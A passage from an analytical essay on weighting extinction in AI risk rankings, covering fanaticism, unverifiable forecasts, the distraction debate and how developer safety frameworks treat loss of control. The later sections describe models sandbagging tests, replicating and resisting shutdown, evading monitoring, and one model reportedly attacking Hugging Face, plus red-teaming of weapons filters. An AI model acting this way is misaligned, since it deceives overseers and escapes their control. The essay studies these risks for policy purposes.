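Averaging across the moral views is harder to justify. It gives M = 18,000, almost all of it from the third view. This result depends on using a present death as the common unit, which assumes that a death matters equally on all three views and that they differ only about the future. One could just as well assume that extinction is equally bad on all three views and that they differ only in how much of that badness comes from the deaths. Each view would then contribute 1 ÷ M, the deaths' share of the badness. The average share is about one half, which corresponds to M = 2. The same credences therefore support a weight of 18,000 or 2, depending on the unit, and the three views provide no basis for choosing the unit.

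Two other methods are less sensitive to the largest weight. The median weight, with half the credence on each side, is 3. The geometric mean is about 38. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the weights, so each tenfold increase in a weight adds the same amount to that average.

| Method | M | Break-even probability against the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with a death as the unit | 18,000 | 1 in 18 million |
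| Geometric mean | 38 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Median | 3 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Average, with extinction as the unit | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

The geometric mean is a compromise with little theoretical basis, and it fails if any view gives a weight of zero or less. The median has a clearer meaning in a ranking, because it gives the same order as a vote among the views, weighted by the ranker's credence in each. Such a vote doesn't require a common unit, since it depends only on which domain comes first on each view. But it ignores how much the order matters on each view, so a view on which the wrong order would be a disaster can lose to views on which the order hardly matters.

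With the superforecasters' q of 0.015%, the pandemic ranks first under the first two views and wins by 70% to 30%. If q were 0.05%, loss of control would also rank first under the discounting view, and it would win by 60% to 40%.

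## Whether the extra weight leads to neglect of nearer, measurable harms

An existential weight above 1 can move assessment time away from harms that people can already measure. Critics object that the weight lets remote possibilities outrank likely ones and multiplies probabilities nobody can check. They also object that talk of extinction diverts attention from the people AI harms today, and that a small group chose the values behind the weight. Some of these objections apply even when the weight is 1, because they concern ranking extinction highly for any reason.

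### When a tiny probability wins

Suppose the extra weight M is one million, close to the weight implied by Bostrom's count of future lives, and the probability q that loss of control kills everyone is only one in a trillion. Loss of control then scores 8,200 weighted deaths and outranks the chemical or radiological attack, which scores 1,000 but has a 5% chance of happening. Few people would spend a day's work on a one-in-a-trillion risk. This ranking is an example of fanaticism, in which an enormous stake wins however unlikely it is.

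A weight this large also causes trouble at less extreme probabilities. The attack might start a chain of events that ends in extinction, and the two earlier guesses for that chance, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, added 4,100 or 41 expected deaths to the attack's score. A weight of a million turns these into 4.1 billion or 41 million, which makes the attack's 1,000 direct expected deaths negligible. The same happens to the pandemic. The order of the two events would then depend on guesses about remote consequences, not on death tolls that assessors can estimate from history.

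Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. An infinite stake multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outranks any ordinary problem. The existential weight is finite, however, so the attack ranks first again once q falls below about 1 in 8.2 trillion.

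They also point out that an asteroid strike could threaten humanity's existence, yet societies spend relatively little on preventing one because it is so unlikely. But governments do pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless one to test whether the impact would change its path. That seems a sensible response to an unlikely disaster, and testing AI models is more like looking for asteroids than like moving to another planet.

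### Limiting the stake or ignoring the odds

A ranker can block the fanatical result by limiting how many times worse than everyone's death any outcome can be, an approach philosophers call bounded value. If the limit on M is 100, loss of control scores only 0.82 at a probability of one in a trillion. Any limit below about 122,000 keeps the attack first in this case.

Limiting how bad an outcome can score has a drawback for anyone who counts future lives. Suppose badness approaches the limit gradually, as 100 × (1 − e^(−L/100)), where L is the number of lives lost in multiples of today's population. Losing 500 populations then scores 99.3, and losing 5,000 scores almost exactly 100. A 99% chance of losing 5,000 scores 99, so the ranker would prefer it to the certainty of losing 500, accepting a loss ten times as large to make it one percentage point less likely.

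The limit is easier to defend if M was never based on a count of lives. If extinction is bad because it ruins living people's projects, as in Scheffler's examples, its badness has a natural limit.

Another way to block the result is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the same approach in 2019, with his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's threshold would keep the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI, about 1 in 6,700 per decade, but drop the estimate of 1 in 100,000 from those who best predicted other people's answers. Monton's would keep even the one-in-a-trillion case. The result therefore depends entirely on the threshold, and nobody has a good argument for a particular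 number.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the risk. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction can be divided into a thousand scenarios with a one-in-a-million chance each, and a ranker who applied Buffon's threshold to each scenario would ignore all of them. It makes more sense to apply a threshold to the whole domain. The threshold also should not apply to the difference that one assessment makes. Wearing a seat belt on a single trip is worthwhile even though it changes the chance of dying by very little.

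### Accepting fanaticism or turning down good trades

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a drawback. They consider a series of trades. The first exchanges a programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives for one that has a 99.9% chance of saving 10,000, and almost anyone would accept it. Each later trade again multiplies the lives by ten and the probability by 0.999. After about 27,600 trades, the chance of saving anybody is about one in a trillion.

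A theory can respond to these offers in three ways:

- It can accept every swap, and so prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance to certainly saving 1,000 people. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless.
- It can refuse a swap somewhere, and so pass up an enormously greater benefit to avoid a tiny drop in probability. They call this timid, and both bounded value and ignoring small probabilities lead to it.
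- It can say that each programme is better than the one before it, but that the last is not better than the first.

Someone ranking risks is left with recklessness or timidity. The last response is ruled out because a ranking requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that recklessness is less bad than the alternative. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like those above. They also have to either rank choices with the same structure differently at different scales or let a minute difference in probability change their answer completely. Wilkinson also objects that if the total value of history has an upper limit, how much a future life adds depends on how much value history already contains. Someone ranking AI risks might then have to ask how well people lived in ancient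 India before deciding what to do.

These are serious drawbacks, but Wilkinson's conclusion is weaker than a fanatical ranking requires. He argues that for any tiny probability, some finite stake is large enough to outweigh a modest certain benefit. He doesn't show that a million times the world's population is large enough at one in a trillion. In the series above, the stake grows tenfold at each swap and ends far beyond any number of people who could ever live. A series that went from 1,000 certain lives to the fanatical case in the same number of steps would raise the stake by only 0.108% for each 0.1% cut in the probability. Someone slightly averse to risk can refuse that trade without turning down an enormous increase in the stake.

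The objection therefore holds when M = 1 million settles a comparison at probabilities that nobody can distinguish from zero. But given the forecasts people have actually made, it doesn't justify ranking loss of control below the attack. Even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, loss of control ranks far above the attack without any extra weight. Safety regulators also routinely act on smaller risks, as Kent's example of nuclear waste showed. A ranker can check for fanaticism by recalculating the order without scenarios less likely than, say, one in a million and seeing whether it changes.

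### Probabilities that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using q at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: by using the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory, or personal judgement. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from craters and orbits, but no AI has caused an extinction and no theory predicts how often one would, so AI forecasters have only judgement. In their view, putting a number on that judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

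A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that their forecasts of very unlikely events are accurate. The usual scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. Forecasting 1% for events that happen 0.01% of the time loses, on average, only about 0.0001 points more per question than forecasting 0.01%, whereas a fifty-fifty guess loses 0.25. Past scores would therefore hardly differ between the two forecasts. Yet at M = 1, loss of control ranks above the pandemic if its probability is 1% and below it if its probability is 0.01%.

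In another essay for AI as Normal Technology, published in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think people who warn of extinction by AI are sincere but wrong, though they agree with them about a good deal. In a 2019 report, a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments didn't pay for it, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that cybersecurity specialists don't routinely model systemic failures, such as an attack that brings down most of the internet for a long time.

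They don't object to multiplying probabilities by harms for biological risk, but they reject extending this to future generations and to extinction by AI. In the worked example, that would mean keeping the attack and the pandemic but removing loss of control.

But the pandemic's probability isn't a measured frequency either. No pandemic in recorded history has killed 820 million people, and to estimate how much AI adds to the danger, a ranker has to guess how many people would attempt an attack and whether a model would help them. This guess is better informed than one about loss of control because pathogens have a long record, but the difference is one of degree. It is a reason to use a wider range for q, not to leave the row out.

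A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two writers on technology and the environment who claim no special knowledge of AI, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They advise readers to examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures, and they think the debate has focused too much on far-fetched extinction scenarios and too little on plausible catastrophes. Their main example is RAND's study, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war but not by greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to produce the gases couldn't also make more warheads.

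RAND seems to have applied different standards to the two scenarios. But correcting this would make extinction by nuclear war easier to imagine, so it isn't a reason to lower q. A better point is that a nuclear war killing billions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. A ranking by expected deaths already accounts for that by giving such a war a very high score.

The best reply to the whole objection is that leaving a risk out also assigns it a number. If the two assessments would be equally useful, a regulator who declines to estimate q and assesses the chemical attack first is acting as if q were below 1 in 8.2 million. Nobody has evidence for that figure either. Aryeh Englander argued similarly in a reader comment on the newsletter when it was called AI Snake Oil. He wrote that if forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions on AI, they are also too unreliable to support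 confidence that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. He accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that governments adopt policies compatible with a range of estimates.

A probability can be uncertain without being small. Suppose a ranker thinks there is a 90% chance that the lowest forecasters are right and q is 0.001%, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and q is 1%. The average is about 0.1%, which is enough for loss of control to tie with the pandemic at M = 1. But anyone can raise the average by announcing a high figure, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand reasons before giving such a figure any credence.

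Narayanan and Kapoor's objection works better against some uses of the forecasts than against others. A ban on a technology can cost billions, so a government that imposes one because of an unverifiable 1% estimate owes people a better justification. Two weeks of testing costs far less and can provide some of the missing evidence. A very rough range is enough to rank loss of control above the attack, but not to decide whether loss of control ranks above the pandemic. A ranker who presents the order of those last two as a calculated result, to one decimal place, is making the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

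### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered that such talk was harmful. A *Nature* editorial called it fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

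Richards and colleagues gave the fullest explanation of how the distraction might work. Governments can pass only so many laws, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have limited money. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so attention tends to concentrate on the same problems. They listed surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects on workers as the problems that would lose out. Rules written to guard against a rogue superintelligence might even make some of these worse. Restricting the open release of models, for example, could keep them out of dangerous hands but also protect monopolies. They wanted research on extinction to continue but to rank below well-documented harms.

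In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) suspected that most signatories of the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance. But existing systems were already harming people, they argued, and work on those harms could begin at once. They also asked why anyone should trust societies to handle future AI if those societies wouldn't do the hard work of handling the AI they already have.

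The second of these points is stronger than the first. Work on a later harm may still have to start now, because evaluators need years to develop tests for capabilities that models don't yet have. But institutions that learn to investigate a biased hiring system, and to make its developer fix it, will be better prepared for a more dangerous system.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The claim requires this talk to have effects that take attention from those harms, such as more hype and investment or more influence for technology executives. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and thought the popularity of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. Even if talk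 of extinction had caused the growth, some of the money could have gone towards fixing present problems. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but critics can check the reasoning for themselves.

### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

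Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

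The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives p-values corrected for testing many hypotheses, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
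|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

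Most of the changes are small increases, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. The exception is a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may have been chance. Across all groups, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

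*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an online commentary on the study, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". People who rate harms on a scale can rate them all highly, but a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose which to address. Five headlines also can't reproduce years of news coverage, and the participants weren't the officials, editors and funders whose attention worried the critics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, rightly concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

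### Attention, laws and money

Evidence about institutions is thinner. In their October 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the coverage of two stories from that year. The news that swarms of AI agents had broken into computer systems over the summer got a smattering of headlines. Coverage was orders of magnitude greater when a researcher named Coxon resigned and predicted that AI could end humanity. This shows that extinction attracts more attention than hacking, but not that it took attention from hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute the earlier lack of interest to hacks being in the news every day and to this one having done no known harm to ordinary people.

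Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public engagement, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to displace much public concern about nearer harms. Gallup polls that Narayanan and Kapoor cite suggest that there is also little such concern to displace, since only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue.

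The record on laws is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. His successor revoked it in January 2025, ending both kinds of protection. But at the international AI summit that Britain hosted days after the order was issued, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. The House of Lords later said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

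Ten American foundations announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present effects. This doesn't show what governments and foundations would have done without warnings of extinction, but it makes it unlikely that those warnings caused work on present harms to collapse in 2023. They may still have had a smaller or slower effect.

The two kinds of work also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does can make other existential risks worse. A society that can't agree on basic facts because of disinformation may respond badly to a pandemic or to an AI system that escapes control. Some work on nearer harms would therefore deserve a place even in a ranking based only on extinction risk.

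When the assessment window is fixed, however, each week that evaluators spend on loss of control is a week they can't spend on other risks. Many present harms also rank low whatever the value of M, because the ranking counts only deaths. If an AI system wrongly stops disability payments to 100,000 people and nobody dies, it scores zero. Even if a ranker treated each stopped payment as a ten-thousandth of a death, an error of this size that was certain to happen would score 10, a hundredth of the chemical attack's score. Lowering M would not help these people, so a ranker who wants to protect them has to count harms other than death or reserve part of the budget for such harms.

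### Whose values set the weight

Cremer and Kemp (2021) made the charge of illegitimacy in *Democratising Risk* while working at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that the most influential writers on existential risk share three beliefs: that technology could create posthuman beings with far better lives than ours, that more happy lives make the world better, and that the effects of our choices on the distant future matter most. Few people hold all three. In one survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted any form of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the first belief, 90% of respondents were men.

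Cremer and Kemp worry that a small group with rich backers is making choices for everyone, though they accept that an unusual belief isn't false just because it is unusual. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by a billionaire couple, had given $196 million to projects on risks from AI, though not all of these concerned existential risk. Ideas from the field had also reached the British prime minister and a report by the UN secretary-general. The field's values can also be hard to see. Under Bostrom's original classification, people who lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, even though most people would call that outcome a success.

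They also note that total utilitarianism tends to dominate averages across moral theories because it assigns so much value to large future populations. The average weight of 18,000 calculated earlier is an example.

The disagreement may have more to do with factual beliefs than with values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures.

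This suggests that much of the public dispute is about q rather than M. But the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and the study covers only the reasoning they expressed. The speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise. People tend not to state what those around them already accept, so the finding is compatible with Cremer and Kemp's suspicion that the field rests on shared values its members rarely examine.

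### A case that counts only people now alive

The best reply to Cremer and Kemp concedes much of their argument. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley agree that governments can't base policy on the premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. Many people reject that premise, and acting on it would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. Governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts for tiny reductions in existential risk, and they would lose most of their citizens' support.

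In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for roads and pollution to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a 17% chance of at least one in a century, or about 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

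They then consider a package of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety. Their calculation for the United States has these steps:

- The package costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- Since at least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe, each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points. For 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected lives.
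- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
- About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is about $517 billion, still more than the cost.

Several of these assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. At a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits of that reduction are more than 20 times the costs.

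The assumed reduction in risk is the weakest step in the argument. Its only support is a thought experiment in which readers imagine a thousand worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. If we count only people now alive and keep the other pessimistic assumptions, the package stops being worthwhile if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. Someone who thinks the total risk is only 0.1% per decade would therefore have to believe the package removes more than three quarters of that risk to consider it worthwhile. So the argument avoids Cremer and Kemp's objection but is still vulnerable to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

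The paper's argument is also mostly a case for biosecurity. The authors budget up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of their itemised costs, and don't calculate the benefits of that spending separately. Their result shows that people who care only about the living have good reason to pay for preventing catastrophes in general, but not that loss of control over AI should rank above a pandemic.

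Some argue that little would be lost by leaving future generations out. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction also save lives soon, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify funding them anyway, and measures added later reduce the risk by less. Suppose a pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, and then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. The argument is weaker for permanent disempowerment without mass death, because an analysis that values only prevented deaths would not justify spending to prevent it.

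Cost-benefit analysis also depends on value judgments. The $7 million reflects what Americans will pay to reduce their own risks, and the calculation leaves out everyone in other countries. Cremer and Kemp would prefer surveys and public deliberation. But American agencies have used cost-benefit analysis for decades under laws and orders that elected officials can change, which gives it a better claim to legitimacy than a weight derived from one philosopher's estimate of the future population.

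Shulman and Thornley also account for citizens who care about later generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on projects that mainly benefit the future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization.

A regulator could use the same idea to set M with some public backing. If people would pay $100 for a small cut in extinction risk for their own sake and another $20 for the sake of later generations, M is 1.2. Under the superforecasters' median, loss of control outranks the pandemic only if M is above about 7, so people would have to pay more than six times as much for later generations as for themselves. A private foundation can adopt a weight that high because it is spending its own money, but a regulator would need evidence that the public agrees with it.

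## How current frameworks and laws score existential outcomes

Developers and lawmakers rarely publish a weight for extinction, but they have to say which harms are serious enough to act on, and in doing so they place extinction somewhere on a scale. They can use a single threshold that separates harms above a certain size from all others, a capped scale with several levels and no upper limit on the top one, or a scale with a further level for existential outcomes alone. They can also ask separately whether people could recover, whatever the death toll. The table applies each design to the worked example, with permanent disempowerment as a fourth case.

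| Design | Attack, 20,000 deaths | Pandemic, 820 million deaths | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment, no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 1,000 deaths | above | above | above | below |
| Capped scale, top level from 1 million deaths | second-highest level | top level | top level | no score unless the scale counts more than deaths |
| Added existential level | an ordinary level | highest ordinary level | existential level | existential level |
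| Separate test of recovery | recoverable | recoverable | not recoverable | not recoverable |

A threshold and a capped scale both treat the pandemic the same as extinction. Most AI policies and laws use thresholds, though some also include part of a recovery test.

### Thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards they require. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The first version, from December 2023, explicitly included existential risk. The current definition doesn't mention it, but extinction would far exceed the threshold.

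OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The threshold keeps lesser harms from diverting that attention. But above the threshold, the definition does not distinguish between a chemical attack that kills 20,000 people and an event that kills 8.2 billion.

Legal thresholds are much lower. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. The framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses the same figures but counts serious injuries as well as deaths. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Later amendments brought the act closer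 to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, does not use a death toll to define the risks it covers. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They set their own measurable tiers for deciding what is acceptable. The Code lists irreversible or hard-to-reverse damage among the features that help identify a systemic risk, but it doesn't specify how to weigh permanence against a death toll.

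A low threshold suits a law that determines which dangers companies must assess and report. The threshold can't rank those dangers, and the legislators probably didn't expect it to. For existential outcomes, the "single incident" requirement is a bigger problem than the threshold of 50, because gradual disempowerment might involve no incident, deaths or property damage.

OpenAI lists loss of control as a separate category in the governance framework. The category includes a model that evades its developer's controls, and one that acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Both examples concern the behaviour of a particular model, so the category leaves out a gradual handover of control in which every system obeys its operator.

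### OpenAI's five criteria

A threshold on deaths is only one of the conditions in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", which it tests for before every major release, if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
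- Severe: the harm reaches the threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: people couldn't cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

The last criterion comes closest to a test of irreversibility, but harm can meet it by being either immediate or irreversible. A chemical attack qualifies because its victims die at once, even though humanity recovers. OpenAI also gives no extra priority to capabilities that meet the criterion, and tracks them in the same way whether the worst outcome is thousands of deaths or the end of humanity.

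Within a category, severity does affect what OpenAI tests first. It groups biological and chemical weapons together but gives priority to biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for both. This matches the worked example, where the pandemic outranks the attack even at the low end of its range. Using the biological results for both also saves time, though it could miss a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology. OpenAI kept the priority on biological tests in its 2026 governance framework.

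Severity does not determine which risks OpenAI tracks. OpenAI thinks nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones, and studies them first for that reason. But it has moved both from its tracked categories to "research categories", where it develops tests and threat models for later use. One reason, which concerns only what OpenAI can measure, is that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so the company can't fully study the danger by itself. The other is that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which lowers the probability of an attack.

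### What the measurability criterion does to loss of control

Four of OpenAI's five research categories bear on loss of control: long-range autonomy (carrying out a long harmful plan without human direction), sandbagging (performing worse in tests than in real use), autonomous replication (surviving, spreading and resisting shutdown), and undermining safeguards. The fifth covers nuclear and radiological risks. Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked model autonomy as a single category. It then kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and made long-range autonomy and replication research categories, because it didn't think their threat models were mature enough.

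Requiring a test makes sense for the framework's main purpose. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model above certain capability levels until it has adequate safeguards, and nobody can enforce that commitment without a way to find out which level a model has reached. The company also gives the research categories some attention. If a model reaches a high level in any tracked category, the company must also report on its safeguards against the model acting on its own.

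But measurability isn't part of an outcome's severity or likelihood. A ranker who copied all five criteria would put loss of control below biological weapons partly because evaluators don't yet know how to test for it. A good new test would move loss of control up the ranking even if the danger hadn't changed. Measurability should help decide which assessments are worth doing now, but it shouldn't count toward the severity score.

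The governance framework of 2026 does include OpenAI's attempt at a scale for loss of control, with three tiers:

- At tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow tests with heavy prompting.
- At tier 2, it roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably escape detection across several kinds of test.
- At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can't be reliably monitored for attempts to evade control.

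OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change a good deal. The tiers describe what a model can do rather than what would happen to people, so a model that might cause a week-long disaster and one that might cause a permanent disaster could both be tier 3. To partly compensate for weak tests, OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

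### Faster AI research as a warning sign

The leading developers do measure one possible cause of loss of control, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. They worry that capabilities could improve faster than people can test them and build safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement at two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The stated danger at the "Critical" level includes losing human control of the AI system.

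Anthropic's safety policy has a lower threshold, which is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met this threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

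The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has a similar level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. For weapons and cyberattacks, the company asks whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". This is closer to multiplying probability by harm than OpenAI's definition, but the levels specify no death toll for "severe scale". Google DeepMind first took an exploratory approach to misalignment, based on whether a model could reason well enough to undermine human control. In the 2025 version, it extended its precautions to models that could speed up AI research to a destabilising degree.

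| Developer | Harm from misuse | Warning sign for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | a generational improvement in a fifth of the time |
| Anthropic | similar figures in its first policy of 2023 | AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind | additional expected harm "at severe scale" | progress substantially faster than historical rates |

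None of these warning signs measures an outcome. People could stay in control even if research ran at five times the old pace, or lose control without any speedup. To turn the warning sign into a score, a ranker still has to estimate the chance that faster research leads to a loss of control and the chance that the loss is permanent. Even so, it's useful for a developer to commit in advance to how it will respond when research speeds up, because direct evidence of a permanent loss of control would come too late to act on.

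Safeguards against weapons are easier to check. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to build an in-house method for finding ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic compared the two and declared the goal complete in October 2026. It's hard to imagine an equally clear test of whether a society could take back control of its future.

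### Revisions since August 2026

OpenAI announced plans on 18 August 2026 to further develop the framework that contains its definition of severe harm, after one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* calls this a rewrite and notes that much of the document dates from 2023.

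OpenAI kept using the existing framework in the meantime. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI uses "Critical" for capabilities that create a new kind of threat without a ready precedent, even if that threat could not end humanity. Its example for biological weapons is a new pathogen that could cause millions of deaths, which humanity would be able to recover from. At this higher level, OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still developing the model, not only when it releases it.

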